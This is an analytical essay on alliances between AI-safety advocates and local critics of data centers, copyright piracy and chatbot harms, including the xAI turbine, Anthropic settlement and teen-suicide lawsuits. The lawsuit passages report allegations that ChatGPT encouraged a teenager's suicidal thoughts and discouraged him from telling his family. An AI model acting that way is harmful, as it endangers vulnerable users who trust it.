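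McCoy calls jobs, surveillance, children's safety and data centers "symptoms". He thinks the underlying problem is a group of investors and executives who answer to nobody and are gathering enormous power. He believes that people who fear extinction have been trying to address the same problem from another angle.

This makes the alliance look natural, but it also redefines the problem. Public ownership might make AI companies accountable, but a very powerful AI that nobody knows how to control could be just as deadly in public hands. McCoy could fairly reply that the billionaires are the ones building it, so restraining them comes first either way. But a partner who accepts his version has no obvious reason to keep trying to slow AI once the companies answer to the government, and this is the kind of blurred agreement that Critch warned about.

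John Sherman, who worked in television and video production for decades before an article about extinction drew him in, is now president of the AI Risk Network. He is blunter about his goal, saying that his main concern is existential risk but that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". He says that people in AI safety who won't consider this approach aren't getting anywhere.

Sherman imagines a family in Ohio. The father is uneasy about new AI policies at his office, and a developer is building a data center behind the neighborhood school. A teenager spends hours on ChatGPT, and a daughter at college wants to drop out and work in construction. Sherman wants safety advocates to engage with all of these worries while being open about their larger concern. He thinks people can understand the idea that companies are building something they can't control and that experts say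 could kill everybody, and he wants local people to explain it to their neighbors.

His own record shows how hard it is to speak to an angry public and a cautious profession at once. The Center for AI Safety hired him to lead its public engagement and parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, after clips circulated in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the wording and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI down. Transformer's article, written after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, nevertheless argues that organizing makes violence less likely because it gives frightened people something else to do. It notes that decades of climate activism haven't led to much violence against oil executives. That is reassuring, but it is only one comparison, and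 the climate movement had much longer to grow.

Some of the people McCoy and Sherman hope to recruit don't want candid safety advocates as allies. In *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, an essay for The Intercept, Lennard (2026) complains that presenting a choice between AI apocalypse and AI redemption distracts people from data centers and AI weapons while technology executives get rich. Someone who agrees with Lennard may think that speaking honestly about extinction helps the other side. But opinion on the left is divided. Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026) argues that the left shouldn't dismiss AI's dangers as hype, and that organized labor and state regulation should tackle them together.

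Winning support from the political right is a separate difficulty. A reader who liked much of Transformer's article warned that the approach could turn stopping the AI race into a left-wing cause, which a right-wing administration would have no reason to adopt. The reader thought populist conservatives would be horrified by both extinction and permanent dependence on government payments if someone explained these prospects in conservatives' own terms. Data centers may be one of the easier issues on which to make that appeal. In Wisconsin, 62 percent of Republicans and 77 percent of Democrats thought the costs of data centers outweighed the benefits, according to MultiState's *AI Infrastructure Faces Growing Threats from Ballot Measures*. But people who agree about data centers don't necessarily agree about AI, and Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* predicted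 that a broad coalition of AI skeptics would be hard to assemble.

McCoy and Sherman make a convincing case that safety advocates are weak on their own. It is less clear whether the strength they gain from allies would ever go toward reducing catastrophic risk. Transformer cites a 2025 poll in which existential risk came last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group. The article treats this as a reason to join a coalition, but Leicht would cite the same result as evidence that action on existential risk would be the first demand the coalition dropped. The article admits that there are no hard numbers showing that a broader movement would make regulation easier to pass. The organizers can reply that the narrow approach has achieved little after years of trying.

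### A clause about untested models

One way to stop partners from dropping the demand is to write it into their laws at the start. A LessWrong contributor suggested this in 2026, while campaigning for a congressional candidate in New York. The contributor didn't think a data center moratorium was good policy, but could tolerate parts of one if it strengthened the opposition to AI and gave safety advocates a stake.

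In the first example, the contributor imagines talking to a relative on a county commission who is working on a data center ban. The contributor asks her to slip in a clause forbidding AI companies to ship untested models to the county. She says this sounds like a matter for the state. The contributor doesn't care and would let the companies fight the clause, because the point is to get people thinking about what an "untested model" is.

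The contributor's second example was adding a clause about frontier models to any statewide ballot measure to ban data centers, since even a measure that fails puts a message in front of many voters. The contributor admitted that most people might not know or think about the clause, but considered this acceptable because the clause pointed "in the same direction as the data center ban".

There were plenty of measures to attach it to. MultiState reported that campaigners in Ohio had proposed a statewide ban on data centers that need at least 25 megawatts, and that communities in several other states wanted prohibitions or a requirement that voters approve new sites.

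The proposal is open in some respects. The contributor described it on a public website, and anyone could read the clause in the measure. In the imagined conversation, the commissioner knows what she is adding. If she explained it at a public hearing, the plan would be hard to call deceptive, even if the clause looked odd next to rules on noise and water.

The ballot measure is more doubtful. Leahy and Gabe's test is whether silence predictably leaves people believing something false. The contributor expects most voters to think they are voting only on buildings, and is content with that, so printing the words isn't enough to make the measure open. California limits each initiative to a single subject, partly to stop campaigners from attaching an obscure provision to a popular one. A judge might well treat data centers and AI models as one subject, but the concern behind the rule would still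 apply.

The plan also undermines its own goal, because a clause that voters overlook can't get them thinking about untested models. If they notice it, the clause can start a conversation, but the ban might also lose some votes, and the residents who wrote the ban should have a say in taking that risk. They should also have a say in whether to "make 'em fight it", because the county, not the contributor, would pay to defend a clause that it may have no power to enforce.

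A better version would put the rule on AI models in the title and the official summary, with one sentence on why it is there. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, does something similar in *AI Regulation*, part of its guide to local data center policy. The guide says outright that rules for AI belong with rules for data centers, so that any center a community accepts can't serve technology that harms people. AI Now is mainly concerned with harms to workers and communities rather than extinction, but a resident who reads its guide can see that the group wants to regulate both AI and data centers.

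Stating the purpose may also make limits on AI easier to extend. Another LessWrong commenter hoped that a treaty would ban something with the declared aim of preventing artificial general intelligence, and that governments would later ban more things as that aim turned out to require it. Those later bans would depend on that declared aim. A county that bans data centers to protect its water gives nobody a reason to widen the ban to dangerous models, and a clause that voters never noticed gives very little reason to do so.

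### Refusing an imperfect brake

The critics question the motives of safety advocates who join these disputes, but in *Taking AI Safety Seriously*, a November 2026 essay for The American Prospect, Hauser questioned those who hold back. Hauser writes for the Revolving Door Project, which scrutinizes the executive branch and wants the next Democratic administration to keep senior people from AI companies out of AI policy jobs.

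Hauser starts from the claim that people in a crisis drop earlier priorities, stop demanding precision, and accept a solution to the main problem almost regardless of its side effects. For example, chemotherapy patients lose white blood cells, hair and muscle. Russia tried to starve Napoleon's invading army in 1812 by destroying food that its own people needed. People may have to knock down part of a building to contain a fire.

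According to Hauser, safety advocates and the effective altruists who fund them mean it literally when they speak of the death of humanity. If they do believe it, we would expect them to give up some of the policies they prefer. If they complain about much smaller harms instead, people may suspect that the danger isn't real.

The LessWrong post *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are the public faces of AI safety* and the discussion under it apply similar reasoning to data centers. On this view, it is "confusing" to say that AI might kill everyone and then oppose a data center moratorium. Ordinary people hear most of the warnings from the heads of AI companies, who conspicuously don't say "shut it down", so they suspect that a stranger with the same combination of views is on the companies' side.

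One participant in the discussion replied that there are many positions between a moratorium and cheering for the leading companies. Another mentioned people like Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who would say that not building data centers is fine but won't help very much. People who hold that view can say so sincerely, without campaigning for a measure they think is weak.

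Hauser's comparisons all involve a sacrifice that works. Doctors use chemotherapy because it kills cancer cells, and a patient who refuses a useless drug with the same side effects isn't denying that they have cancer. Leicht and Mowshowitz object to a moratorium mainly because they expect it to move AI development abroad. If they are right, the sacrifice would spread the danger to other countries.

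Someone can also oppose a pause because they want a particular company to stay ahead. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, argues that precautions are burdensome and that only a company with a lead can take them. If the leading companies stopped, the trailing ones would catch up, and the companies still competing would take more risks. Someone who fears AI could coherently oppose a pause by a few companies for this reason. The argument applies less well to a national moratorium, which would bind the trailing American companies too, though not the foreign ones. Decker also thinks that AI has no realistic path to killing everyone for at least three years, so he isn't quite the person Hauser has in mind.

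Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, finds even the thoughtful versions of this position troubling. He is responding to the writer Scott Alexander, who wants to keep open a plan for the more careful companies to build dangerous AI first and use their lead to make it safe. Buterin says that outsiders who learn that people sincerely expect such danger and are still building at full speed will naturally wonder whether those people belong to a death cult. He attributes the plan to a shift among AI intellectuals in the San Francisco Bay Area from "large-coalition" to "small-coalition" thinking. His account suggests that the suspicion Hauser describes is real, but that the people who provoke it may be sincere.

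Alexander gives other evidence of sincerity in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He points out that the heads of AI companies were giving the same warnings before they had companies. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, in which more than half gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Refusing to support a moratorium is weak evidence that someone doesn't believe these warnings, because people who do believe them may still be wrong about data centers, fear looking foolish, or feel loyal to friends in the industry.

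The same caution applies to people who support a moratorium. Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* criticizes Sanders's moratorium but doesn't consider his talk of AI safety spurious, citing his work on job losses and his conversations with researchers such as Hinton. A participant in another Asterisk discussion left motives aside and asked why America should use its lead, and the shrinking time it has, to get other countries to adopt a bundle of American labor and environmental priorities. This person thought export controls were an actual safety tool.

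Katja Grace, a safety advocate, sides with Hauser on the downsides of slowing AI. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she writes that the stakes of regulating AI too much are minuscule compared with those of regulating it too little. She expects that badly aimed rules will very often just slow AI by accident, which she considers more or less the right direction. She also finds it strange to worry that a society that stopped developing AI would never start again, and compares this to someone on fire not wanting her to put out the flames in case they could never get warm again.

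Grace's argument is strong against safety advocates who mainly fear overregulation, but it doesn't answer Leicht, who worries about where development would go. It is fair to ask such critics which way of slowing AI they would accept, and Leicht has an answer, since he proposed his own plan. Hauser's suspicion is more reasonable toward someone who says that AI may kill everyone, finds fault with each proposed restriction, and never names one worth supporting.

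## The case that the harms deserve redress for their own sake

Most people entered these disputes for reasons other than slowing AI. In Southaven, Mississippi, some residents live half a mile from gas turbines that power an AI data center just across the state line. They want cleaner air and quieter nights, and they would want the same if the turbines powered a steel mill.

On this view, arguments about good faith and strategy concern other people's conduct and don't affect the residents' own claims. If a driver hits a pedestrian and a campaigner against cars pays for the pedestrian's lawyer, the driver still owes the same amount. The campaigner's aims might be a reason to check any evidence the campaigner supplied, but not to deny the pedestrian compensation.

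People who think this way can also object to the vocabulary. John Sherman called everyday worries about AI "side roads", and Alex McCoy called them "symptoms". Even calling a lawsuit over exhaust fumes "unrelated", which sounds neutral, means judging it by its relevance to human extinction, when a resident with asthma is concerned with the exhaust itself. Anyone who uses the word has already accepted the safety advocates' ranking of what matters.

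Several national groups make the residents' case in general terms. The Revolving Door Project blames the data center build-out for worsening electricity prices, water shortages in dry western states and air pollution from fossil fuels. It also cites a Business Insider analysis that found states give up about $2 million in tax breaks for each permanent full-time job at a data center. The AI Now Institute argues that Americans are underwriting the industry through their taxes and energy bills. It compares this to bailing out banks and carmakers, but says AI's value to the public is less proven. In Democracy Now!'s *Astra Taylor on AI Data Center Resistance*, Taylor says towns used to put up with some pollution from a factory in return for jobs. But a huge data center, she says, may bring between 30 and 100 jobs, often low-paid ones in security or sanitation.

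These groups have larger aims too. Taylor values data centers partly as a "chokepoint" where people without money or access to the president can push back against technology companies. The Revolving Door Project wants publicly owned renewable power. So safety advocates aren't the only people at a county hearing who hope a local dispute will achieve something bigger, and Taylor's views on democracy don't affect whether the turbines pollute.

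### Money and attention

Some critics of the industry would rather not have safety advocates as allies. Müller and Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a European organization that investigates automated decision-making, argue in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* that stories about superintelligence draw money and attention away from the harm AI does now.

They say they take long-term risks seriously and object mainly to one way of weighing them. Some people multiply the probability of extinction by the enormous number of people who might otherwise live. By that calculation, even a 1 percent chance of extinction outweighs anything that happens only to people alive today, including any violation of their rights. Müller and Spielkamp conclude that cooperation between the two camps will fail as long as one side's method is "designed to override the other".

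They also think this focus suits AI companies. If AI stays under control, the companies keep their profits, and if it doesn't, profits no longer matter. Worrying about extinction therefore costs them nothing in the near term, and paying for safety research makes them look responsible. As evidence of influence, Müller and Spielkamp cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, directed to AI safety research. They also cite a fellowship it funded, which placed a technology adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, shortly before he became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI.

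The $336 million that one funder spent on safety is weak evidence of diversion, because the funder might otherwise have spent it on global health rather than on people harmed by AI. The objection to multiplying by future generations also doesn't apply to many safety advocates. Someone who expects AI to kill everybody within twenty years, including everybody in Southaven, has reason to be frightened for people alive today.

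But Müller and Spielkamp identify a real danger for the alliance. An ally who ranks preventing extinction above everything else has a reason, which the neighbors lack, to give up the neighbors' claim whenever that would help prevent extinction.

### Electricity bills

A grievance deserves redress only if it is true. Data centers can raise household electricity bills in two ways. A utility may have to build power lines and plants to serve them, and regulators may let it spread the cost over all its customers. Where power plants sell through an auction, the extra demand also raises the price every buyer pays. But a large, steady customer helps pay the grid's fixed costs, which can leave everyone else with a smaller share.

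The best evidence of harm comes from PJM, which runs the grid in Washington, D.C., and all or part of 13 states, from New Jersey to northern Illinois. PJM holds auctions to pay power plants to be available when demand peaks. Its independent market monitor calculated that demand from existing and planned data centers added about $9.3 billion to the cost of the 2025–26 auction, which totaled $14.7 billion. Utilities pass much of that on to households.

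But a national comparison of states by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group, a consulting firm, found that average electricity prices tended to fall, after inflation, where demand grew most between 2019 and 2024. Spending on aging power lines, storms, wildfires and natural gas explained more of the price increases elsewhere. However, most of the AI build-out came after 2024. AI Now cites estimates that data centers already use about 4.6 percent of American electricity, twice their share in 2018, and that their demand for power will grow 160 percent by 2030.

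Households in New Jersey and Virginia therefore have good grounds for complaint, though the evidence does not show that AI is driving up electricity bills across the country. The obvious remedy for their complaint is a tariff that makes data centers pay the costs they cause.

### Water

Campaigners have exaggerated most about water. Masley says the popular belief that each chatbot prompt uses a bottle of water is mistaken. He also returns to the story about taps running dry near a data center. Its subheading referred to Arizona, where a drought had forced the state to slow home building. Data centers were also being built there, but the story gave no figures connecting the two.

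National figures support him. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centers of all kinds directly consumed about 17 billion gallons of water in 2023. Public water systems withdraw more than twice that in a day. Including the water used to generate the data centers' electricity makes the total roughly thirteen times larger, which is still only about six days of public supply.

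The main reply is that people depend on local water supplies, which a national average doesn't describe. Taylor says the problem depends on where a data center is. In The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, Google's data centers used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021, and the city went to court to keep a newspaper from getting the figures. Without those figures, residents could hardly have made a careful argument about water. Developers can avoid much of the problem by cooling with air, though this usually takes more electricity.

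A misleading headline can also hide a valid claim. If construction damages a neighbor's well, the builder should repair it, even if the finished data center uses none of that water. But the neighbor's claim has to be about the construction. If supporters blame the cooling system instead, the company can easily win the argument.

### The turbines near Memphis

Residents' strongest environmental complaint is about air pollution. A company can also pollute the air after skipping an important legal step without causing much measurable damage.

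In 2024, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, opened its first Memphis data center in the southwest of the city, near mostly Black, low-income neighborhoods that already had heavy industrial pollution. TIME reported that the company was running 35 temporary gas turbines there without permits. At TIME's request, researchers at the University of Tennessee compared satellite data from before and after June 2024. They found that average nitrogen dioxide levels had risen by 3 percent and peak levels in the immediate area by 79 percent.

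University of Memphis researchers reported less cause for concern in The Conversation's *Air quality analysis reveals minimal changes after xAI data center opens*. They modeled how emissions would spread over two nearby neighborhoods and estimated that fine particles would increase by about 1 percent. Satellite data showed no significant change in fine particles, and two days of ground measurements in June 2025 closely matched the model.

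The two studies are compatible because they measured different pollutants, and a peak can rise sharply while the average barely moves. The Memphis researchers also relied on emissions the company reported and assumed that the turbines were running normally. The closest neighborhoods had no permanent monitors, and the equipment on the ground couldn't detect traces of chemicals such as benzene. The 1 percent increase they estimated was on top of a fine-particle level already above the national limit.

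Residents got some redress without a trial. After lawyers for the civil rights organization NAACP gave formal notice that they would sue, xAI removed all but 15 of the turbines and got a permit for those, according to Oil & Gas Watch.

The company then did much the same thing on a larger scale for its second Memphis data center, Colossus 2, which it powered with turbines over the state line in Southaven. Pallone (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote to Musk that documents from the litigation revealed a "frantic pace". In August 2025, a company consultant told Mississippi regulators that 13 turbines would be running by early September. There were soon 27 turbines without air permits.

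The NAACP, represented by Earthjustice, sued in April 2026. The 27 turbines could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides and 19 tons of formaldehyde a year, according to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*. Those figures are potential emissions, and actual emissions may be lower. American law uses potential emissions because a company is supposed to get its permit, and install the best available controls, before it builds. The NAACP wants the court to stop the unpermitted turbines, require those controls and impose a penalty for each day of violation.

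The company argued that its turbines were "mobile sources" and therefore exempt, and the Justice Department took its side. On October 20, a federal judge rejected the department's attempt to end the case, and on October 30 the judge denied the company's own motion to dismiss. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* reports that the judge rejected the mobile-source argument. *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX’s Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit* (Ireland, 2026) reports that the judge also confirmed the NAACP's right to sue under the Clean Air Act. These rulings let the case proceed, but they don't establish how much harm the turbines have done.

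Estimates of future harm are less certain. In March 2026, Mississippi regulators gave xAI a permit for dozens of turbines in Southaven. A month earlier, the Southern Environmental Law Center's *New study finds proposed xAI gas plant could worsen regional air pollution* (2026) reported an estimate that the 41 permanent turbines xAI planned would cause $30 million to $44 million in health damage a year. The estimate comes from a model of turbines that weren't yet running. An environmental health scientist led the study, but the center, which also represents the NAACP, commissioned it.

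Some of the harm is evident without modeling the pollution. NAACP members were losing sleep, gardening less and having family over less often, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk’s xAI to Shut Down*. Even if the pollution turns out to be modest, they had a right to the review and controls that the law requires before a power plant starts up next to them.

### The pirated books

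In the best-known copyright case, authors received the largest payment ever made in a US copyright class action, but for a narrower wrong than many people assume.

The thriller writer Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in 2024. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated books, mostly from the online collections Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, and kept them in a permanent library. It had also bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned the pages.

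Judge William Alsup considered these acts separately in June 2025. He held that training a model on the books was fair use, because the model used them to learn how to produce something new. The authors hadn't claimed that Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, gave users copies of their books. He also held that scanning purchased books was fair use. But he held that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library out of pirated copies, even if it might later use some of them for training, and he sent that part of the case to trial.

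Anthropic settled before the trial for $1.5 billion. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who had taken over the case, approved the settlement on July 20 in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). The settlement pays about $3,000 for each of 482,460 works, four times the usual legal minimum of $750. The maximum for willful infringement is $150,000 per work, so a jury could in theory have awarded more than $72 billion.

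An author may not receive $3,000, because legal fees and expenses come out first and many authors have to share the rest with a publisher. The authors' lawyers asked for $300 million and later for $187.5 million. Martínez-Olguín awarded them $101.6 million, because the larger sum would have been a windfall for the hours they had worked. After fees and the expenses she allowed for, about $3,100 is left for each work claimed by April, not counting interest. Claims covered 91.3 percent of the works, whereas Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) cites estimates that participation in class actions averages below 10 percent.

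The settlement left out many authors, including those who hadn't registered their copyright in time. It requires Anthropic to destroy the pirated files, but not any of its models. Anthropic said it hadn't trained any commercially released language model on either pirate collection. Authors kept the right to sue over what Claude writes and over anything Anthropic did from August 25, 2025 onward.

So the complaint about piracy is well founded, and authors have largely prevailed on it. Their broader complaint, that companies should have to pay to train on lawfully acquired books, is still in dispute. Alsup ruled against them, but his ruling doesn't bind other judges. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the piracy claims, so a safety advocate who says that a court made it pay that sum for training its models on books is wrong.

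### Two families' lawsuits

The injuries in the chatbot cases are much worse, and it is harder to prove who is responsible for them.

Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in 2024, when he was 14. She sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, along with its founders and Google, which had close ties to the company. She alleged that her son had become emotionally dependent on a chatbot that posed as a romantic partner, and that Character.AI had released it to children without adequate safeguards or warnings. She argued mainly that the app was a defective product and that the defendants had been negligent.

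The product theory matters because a manufacturer can be liable for a dangerous design, while American law gives speech much more protection. Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. In May 2025, the judge declined to accept that argument at that early stage and let most of Garcia's claims proceed, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) also describes. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused Sewell's death.

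Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in California in August 2025, after the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They claim unsafe product design and wrongful death, according to *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), a press release from Tech Justice Law Project, which represents the family. The Raines allege that ChatGPT encouraged Adam's suicidal thoughts and helped him plan his death. According to Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study*, ChatGPT mentioned suicide six times as often as Adam did and discouraged him from confiding in his family. Fortune (2025) reports a further allegation that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but didn't end them.

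OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT was to blame. It said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, according to ThePrint's *In court, OpenAI says ChatGPT not to blame for teen’s death*.

Both accounts of the conversations could be true, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line a hundred times and still continue a conversation it should have stopped. The transcripts should make it fairly easy to establish what ChatGPT wrote. Adam's parents have to prove that a safer design would have saved him, which will be much harder. Their grievance is serious and partly documented, but OpenAI's legal responsibility for the death remains in dispute.

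### Which claims an ally can back

These differences affect how a safety advocate comes across when joining a dispute. An advocate can tell a hearing in Memphis that xAI ran dozens of turbines without air permits, and add that their own greatest fear is human extinction. Listeners may find that fear strange, but they can check the claim about the turbines, which is true whatever the advocate's motives. The same goes for Anthropic's pirated library and, in some regions, for the effect of data centers on electricity costs.

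Masley's warning about lost trust applies fully to an advocate who says that AI is draining the nation's water, because the claim is false. It applies less to disputed claims, as long as the advocate describes them as disputed. For example, an advocate can accurately say that the Raines allege ChatGPT killed their son, but an advocate who leaves out "allege" is stating as fact what the family still has to prove.

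Masley would go further, because he thinks residents who knew all the costs and benefits would usually choose to let a data center be built. He may be right about many towns, but a town's overall benefit doesn't settle an individual resident's claim. If a county gains millions in tax revenue while turbine noise keeps one family awake, the family can still ask for quieter turbines.

### Who decides when to settle

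Victims with a sound claim can still lose something by accepting help from people who want to slow AI. Under the 2023 proposal, a legal charity would fund cases that would set precedents and make AI a worse investment. A precedent requires a ruling, but most plaintiffs get paid sooner and with less risk by settling. An ally who wants to slow AI will tend to prefer a trial, public disclosure of company documents and an order against the model itself, while the person who was harmed may prefer money, privacy or an end to the case.

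The Anthropic settlement included a disagreement of this kind, although there is no sign that safety advocates were behind it. One author asked the court to send the case to trial, another wanted Anthropic to delete AI models, and a third wanted it to stop training on scanned books. Martínez-Olguín overruled all three, holding that the last two requests went beyond what the settlement could provide and that a trial could have left the authors with nothing. Only 350 valid requests to leave the settlement arrived on time, covering 1,802 works. If an ally had persuaded the lead plaintiffs to hold out for a ruling against training, hundreds of thousands of claims would have depended on a question that Alsup had already decided in Anthropic's favor.

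In Southaven, residents and their allies could want different remedies. Penalties in a Clean Air Act suit go mostly to the federal treasury, so residents benefit mainly from an order to shut down or clean up the turbines. They might be happy with good pollution controls and less noise. An ally who wanted the data center itself to close would have a reason to reject that deal, and if the deal failed, residents would keep breathing the exhaust while the case continued.

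American rules of legal ethics give clients some protection. The client decides whether to settle, and a third party who pays the lawyer may not direct the lawyer's judgment. But a funder can threaten to stop paying, and a grieving family may find it hard to disappoint people who have helped them. Class actions protect individuals less, because the lead plaintiffs and their lawyers negotiate for everyone, subject to a judge's approval.

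Allies with wider aims can also help plaintiffs. The Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns for changes in how companies design technology, was an expert consultant to the Raines' legal team. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Fortune that the case was about whether OpenAI had released an unsafe product too early to beat its competitors. A safety advocate would be glad to see a jury consider that question. The family has its own reason to raise it, because evidence that OpenAI cut short its safety work would support its negligence claim.

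Some victims also want more than compensation. Garcia and Matthew Raine testified before a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 about the danger chatbots pose to other people's children. Some parents may want a public trial even more than their allies do. But Garcia, who had spoken out as forcefully as anyone, settled four months after she testified, and she had the right to make that decision.

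## The claim that opposition to AI is a front for hidden interests

In 2026, federal officials, investors and groups allied with the AI industry began to argue that residents who fought data centers weren't really speaking for themselves, and blamed foreign donors, the Chinese government, or both for the opposition. Other people accused safety advocates of manufacturing the public's fear of AI, and some accused the AI companies.

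### "Not organic or local"

Interior Secretary Doug Burgum made the best-known accusation on May 18. He complained that some states were banning data centers and said this was "not organic or local", because some of it was "foreign-sourced dark money". The Washington Free Beacon's *Foreign Donors Fuel US Data Center Opposition, Records Show* also quotes a second charge from the speech, that climate campaigners had realized climate change was a losing argument and moved on to data centers, reasoning that "I can lie to them about why their electric bill went up". Critics similarly accuse safety advocates of borrowing a more popular cause because their real one doesn't win enough support.

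The American Energy Institute, which campaigns for domestic energy production, had published a figure in April that seemed to support Burgum. It reported that 12 organizations opposing data centers had received more than $39 million from foreign donors. The largest donor, the British billionaire Alan Parker's Oak Foundation, had given about $18 million, most of it to two environmental groups, 350.org and the Global Alliance for Incinerator Alternatives. Hansjörg Wyss, a Swiss billionaire who has lived in Wyoming for decades, had given nearly $14 million, more than half of it to the Indivisible Project, a progressive organizing group. Nearly all of the rest came from two other foundations, one British and one Danish. The recipients had all signed a December 2025 letter in which more than 230 organizations asked Congress for a national moratorium. The institute's founder wrote in the Washington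 Examiner's *Foreign cash is sabotaging America in AI race against China* that the money trail "runs straight from foreign donors" to local obstruction.

In May the Bitcoin Policy Institute, which mainly advocates for cryptocurrency, extended the claim to China. Its report listed the European donors alongside Chinese state media and nonprofits funded by Neville Roy Singham, a wealthy American Marxist living in Shanghai. The institute said that foreign-linked charities had put more than $2 billion into American advocacy.

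Members of Congress soon asked for investigations. On June 4, Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, requested a briefing from the FBI and the president's science advisers. He cited the Bitcoin Policy Institute and Power the Future, a pro-energy group that accuses environmental organizations of "pretending to be your neighbors". Portuondo (2026) noted in *Republicans probe China’s influence in data center opposition* that neither group had shown that a foreign government had coordinated directly with a particular American campaign.

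On June 10, Senator Tom Cotton appealed to the Justice Department, blaming "a network of foreign actors, led by the Chinese Communist Party", according to *Cotton to DOJ* (2026), a release from his office. In a letter released in July by Rep. Gooden's office (2026), six House members asked the department whether any of the groups should have registered as foreign agents. In September, two committee chairs, Jason Smith and John Moolenaar, urged the IRS to investigate nonprofits with alleged links to China, according to *China ‘throwing gasoline on the fire’ in AI data centers race* (Nomani and Mizell, 2026). On December 3, Representative Pat Fallon, who had also signed the July letter, asked the Justice Department to look into Chinese links to a campaign against a $5 billion project in Maryland, according to *Rep. Pat Fallon asks DOJ to investigate CCP links* (Zimmermann, 2026).

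In NOTUS's *Republicans Are Investigating Anti-Data-Center Nonprofits Over Their China Ties*, Smith says his committee has "tracked down Chinese money" in nonprofits that organize protests, and he calls on the Treasury to end their tax exemption. Nina Olson, director of the Center for Taxpayer Rights, told NOTUS that to do that, the government would probably have to label the nonprofits terrorist organizations or accuse them of taking support from one. Courts might overturn a revocation, but fighting one could still be expensive for a small nonprofit.

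### Money, purpose and effect

These accusations tend to merge three claims that each need their own evidence: that foreign money reached a group, that the donor gave it to fight data centers, and that the money caused the opposition.

The groups on the American Energy Institute's list certainly received money, but the evidence about its purpose is much weaker. Masley (2026), in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, checked the institute's sources and found that the $39 million was the donors' total giving to these climate and progressive organizations. The donors had mostly spread it over ten years or more, so they gave much of it before the data center boom. A spokeswoman for the Wyss Foundation told the Washington Free Beacon that its grants were unrelated to the moratorium letter. The foundation has an obvious reason to say that, and a grant for one purpose can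 free up money for another. But the institute offered no evidence that any donor had data centers in mind.

The Center Square, a news service, presented the money as Chinese in a story that ran in dozens of local papers. The institute hadn't claimed that, either. In the copy that Columbia Gorge News published, an outside expert refers to "direct enemies like Communist China and Russia" and then to "wrong-headed European leftists" within two sentences.

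The $2 billion figure went through a similar change. Masley traced it to a count of all grants from six foreign or foreign-linked sources to American organizations, again mostly over about ten years. The grants went to hundreds of groups working on conservation, health, social justice and other causes. In Cotton's letter, the figure comes immediately after a passage about Singham and the Chinese government, so a reader could easily conclude that the Chinese government had spent the money. The Bitcoin Policy Institute cited, as evidence of the European donors' own ties to China, grants that the Oak Foundation had made to reduce pollution from China's overseas construction program, including one for $1 million in 2018.

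Burgum's charge against the climate campaigners doesn't depend on foreign money, so none of this answers it. But an environmental group is hardly hiding its interest in emissions when it opposes a building that would use as much power as a city, much of it from gas. Some of these groups probably talk about electricity bills because bills persuade more people, but that alone doesn't make what they say about bills a lie.

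Singham's network fits the accusation better. It moved about $278 million into six American nonprofits between 2017 and 2023, and some of the groups he funds follow the Chinese government's line closely. Masley, who otherwise concedes little to the accusers, agrees that the network is trying to influence Americans. A second report from the Bitcoin Policy Institute, in June, covered the Party for Socialism and Liberation, a small party whose leaders overlap heavily with the executives of Singham's nonprofits. According to the report, party members had joined 21 local campaigns against data centers in 14 states.

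The party seems to have mattered in one of those places, Prince George's County, Maryland. It led the campaign there, training residents to canvass and running a petition that drew 20,000 signatures, and the county executive paused permits. Elsewhere it usually had a smaller role. In DeForest, Wisconsin, for example, a residents' group led the opposition. The institute also didn't show that Singham pays for the party, which is more than a decade older than his funding network. Masley could find ties to Singham's circle for only two of the 231 signers of the moratorium letter, and both ties were loose. Investigators may learn more, since the July letter from House members cites a report that a grand jury is examining Singham's funding.

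Even a well-funded network can't have caused opposition that existed before it got involved. By the time Singham's outlets began to write about data centers, in mid-2025, local opponents had already blocked or delayed $64 billion in projects. Masley traces the popular worry about water to articles that Bloomberg and The New York Times published in May 2025, when Google searches for "AI water" first spiked. He thinks the protesters are wrong about water, so it would have been convenient for him to find that Beijing had prompted the protests. The timing doesn't rule out the possibility that foreign groups later made people angrier.

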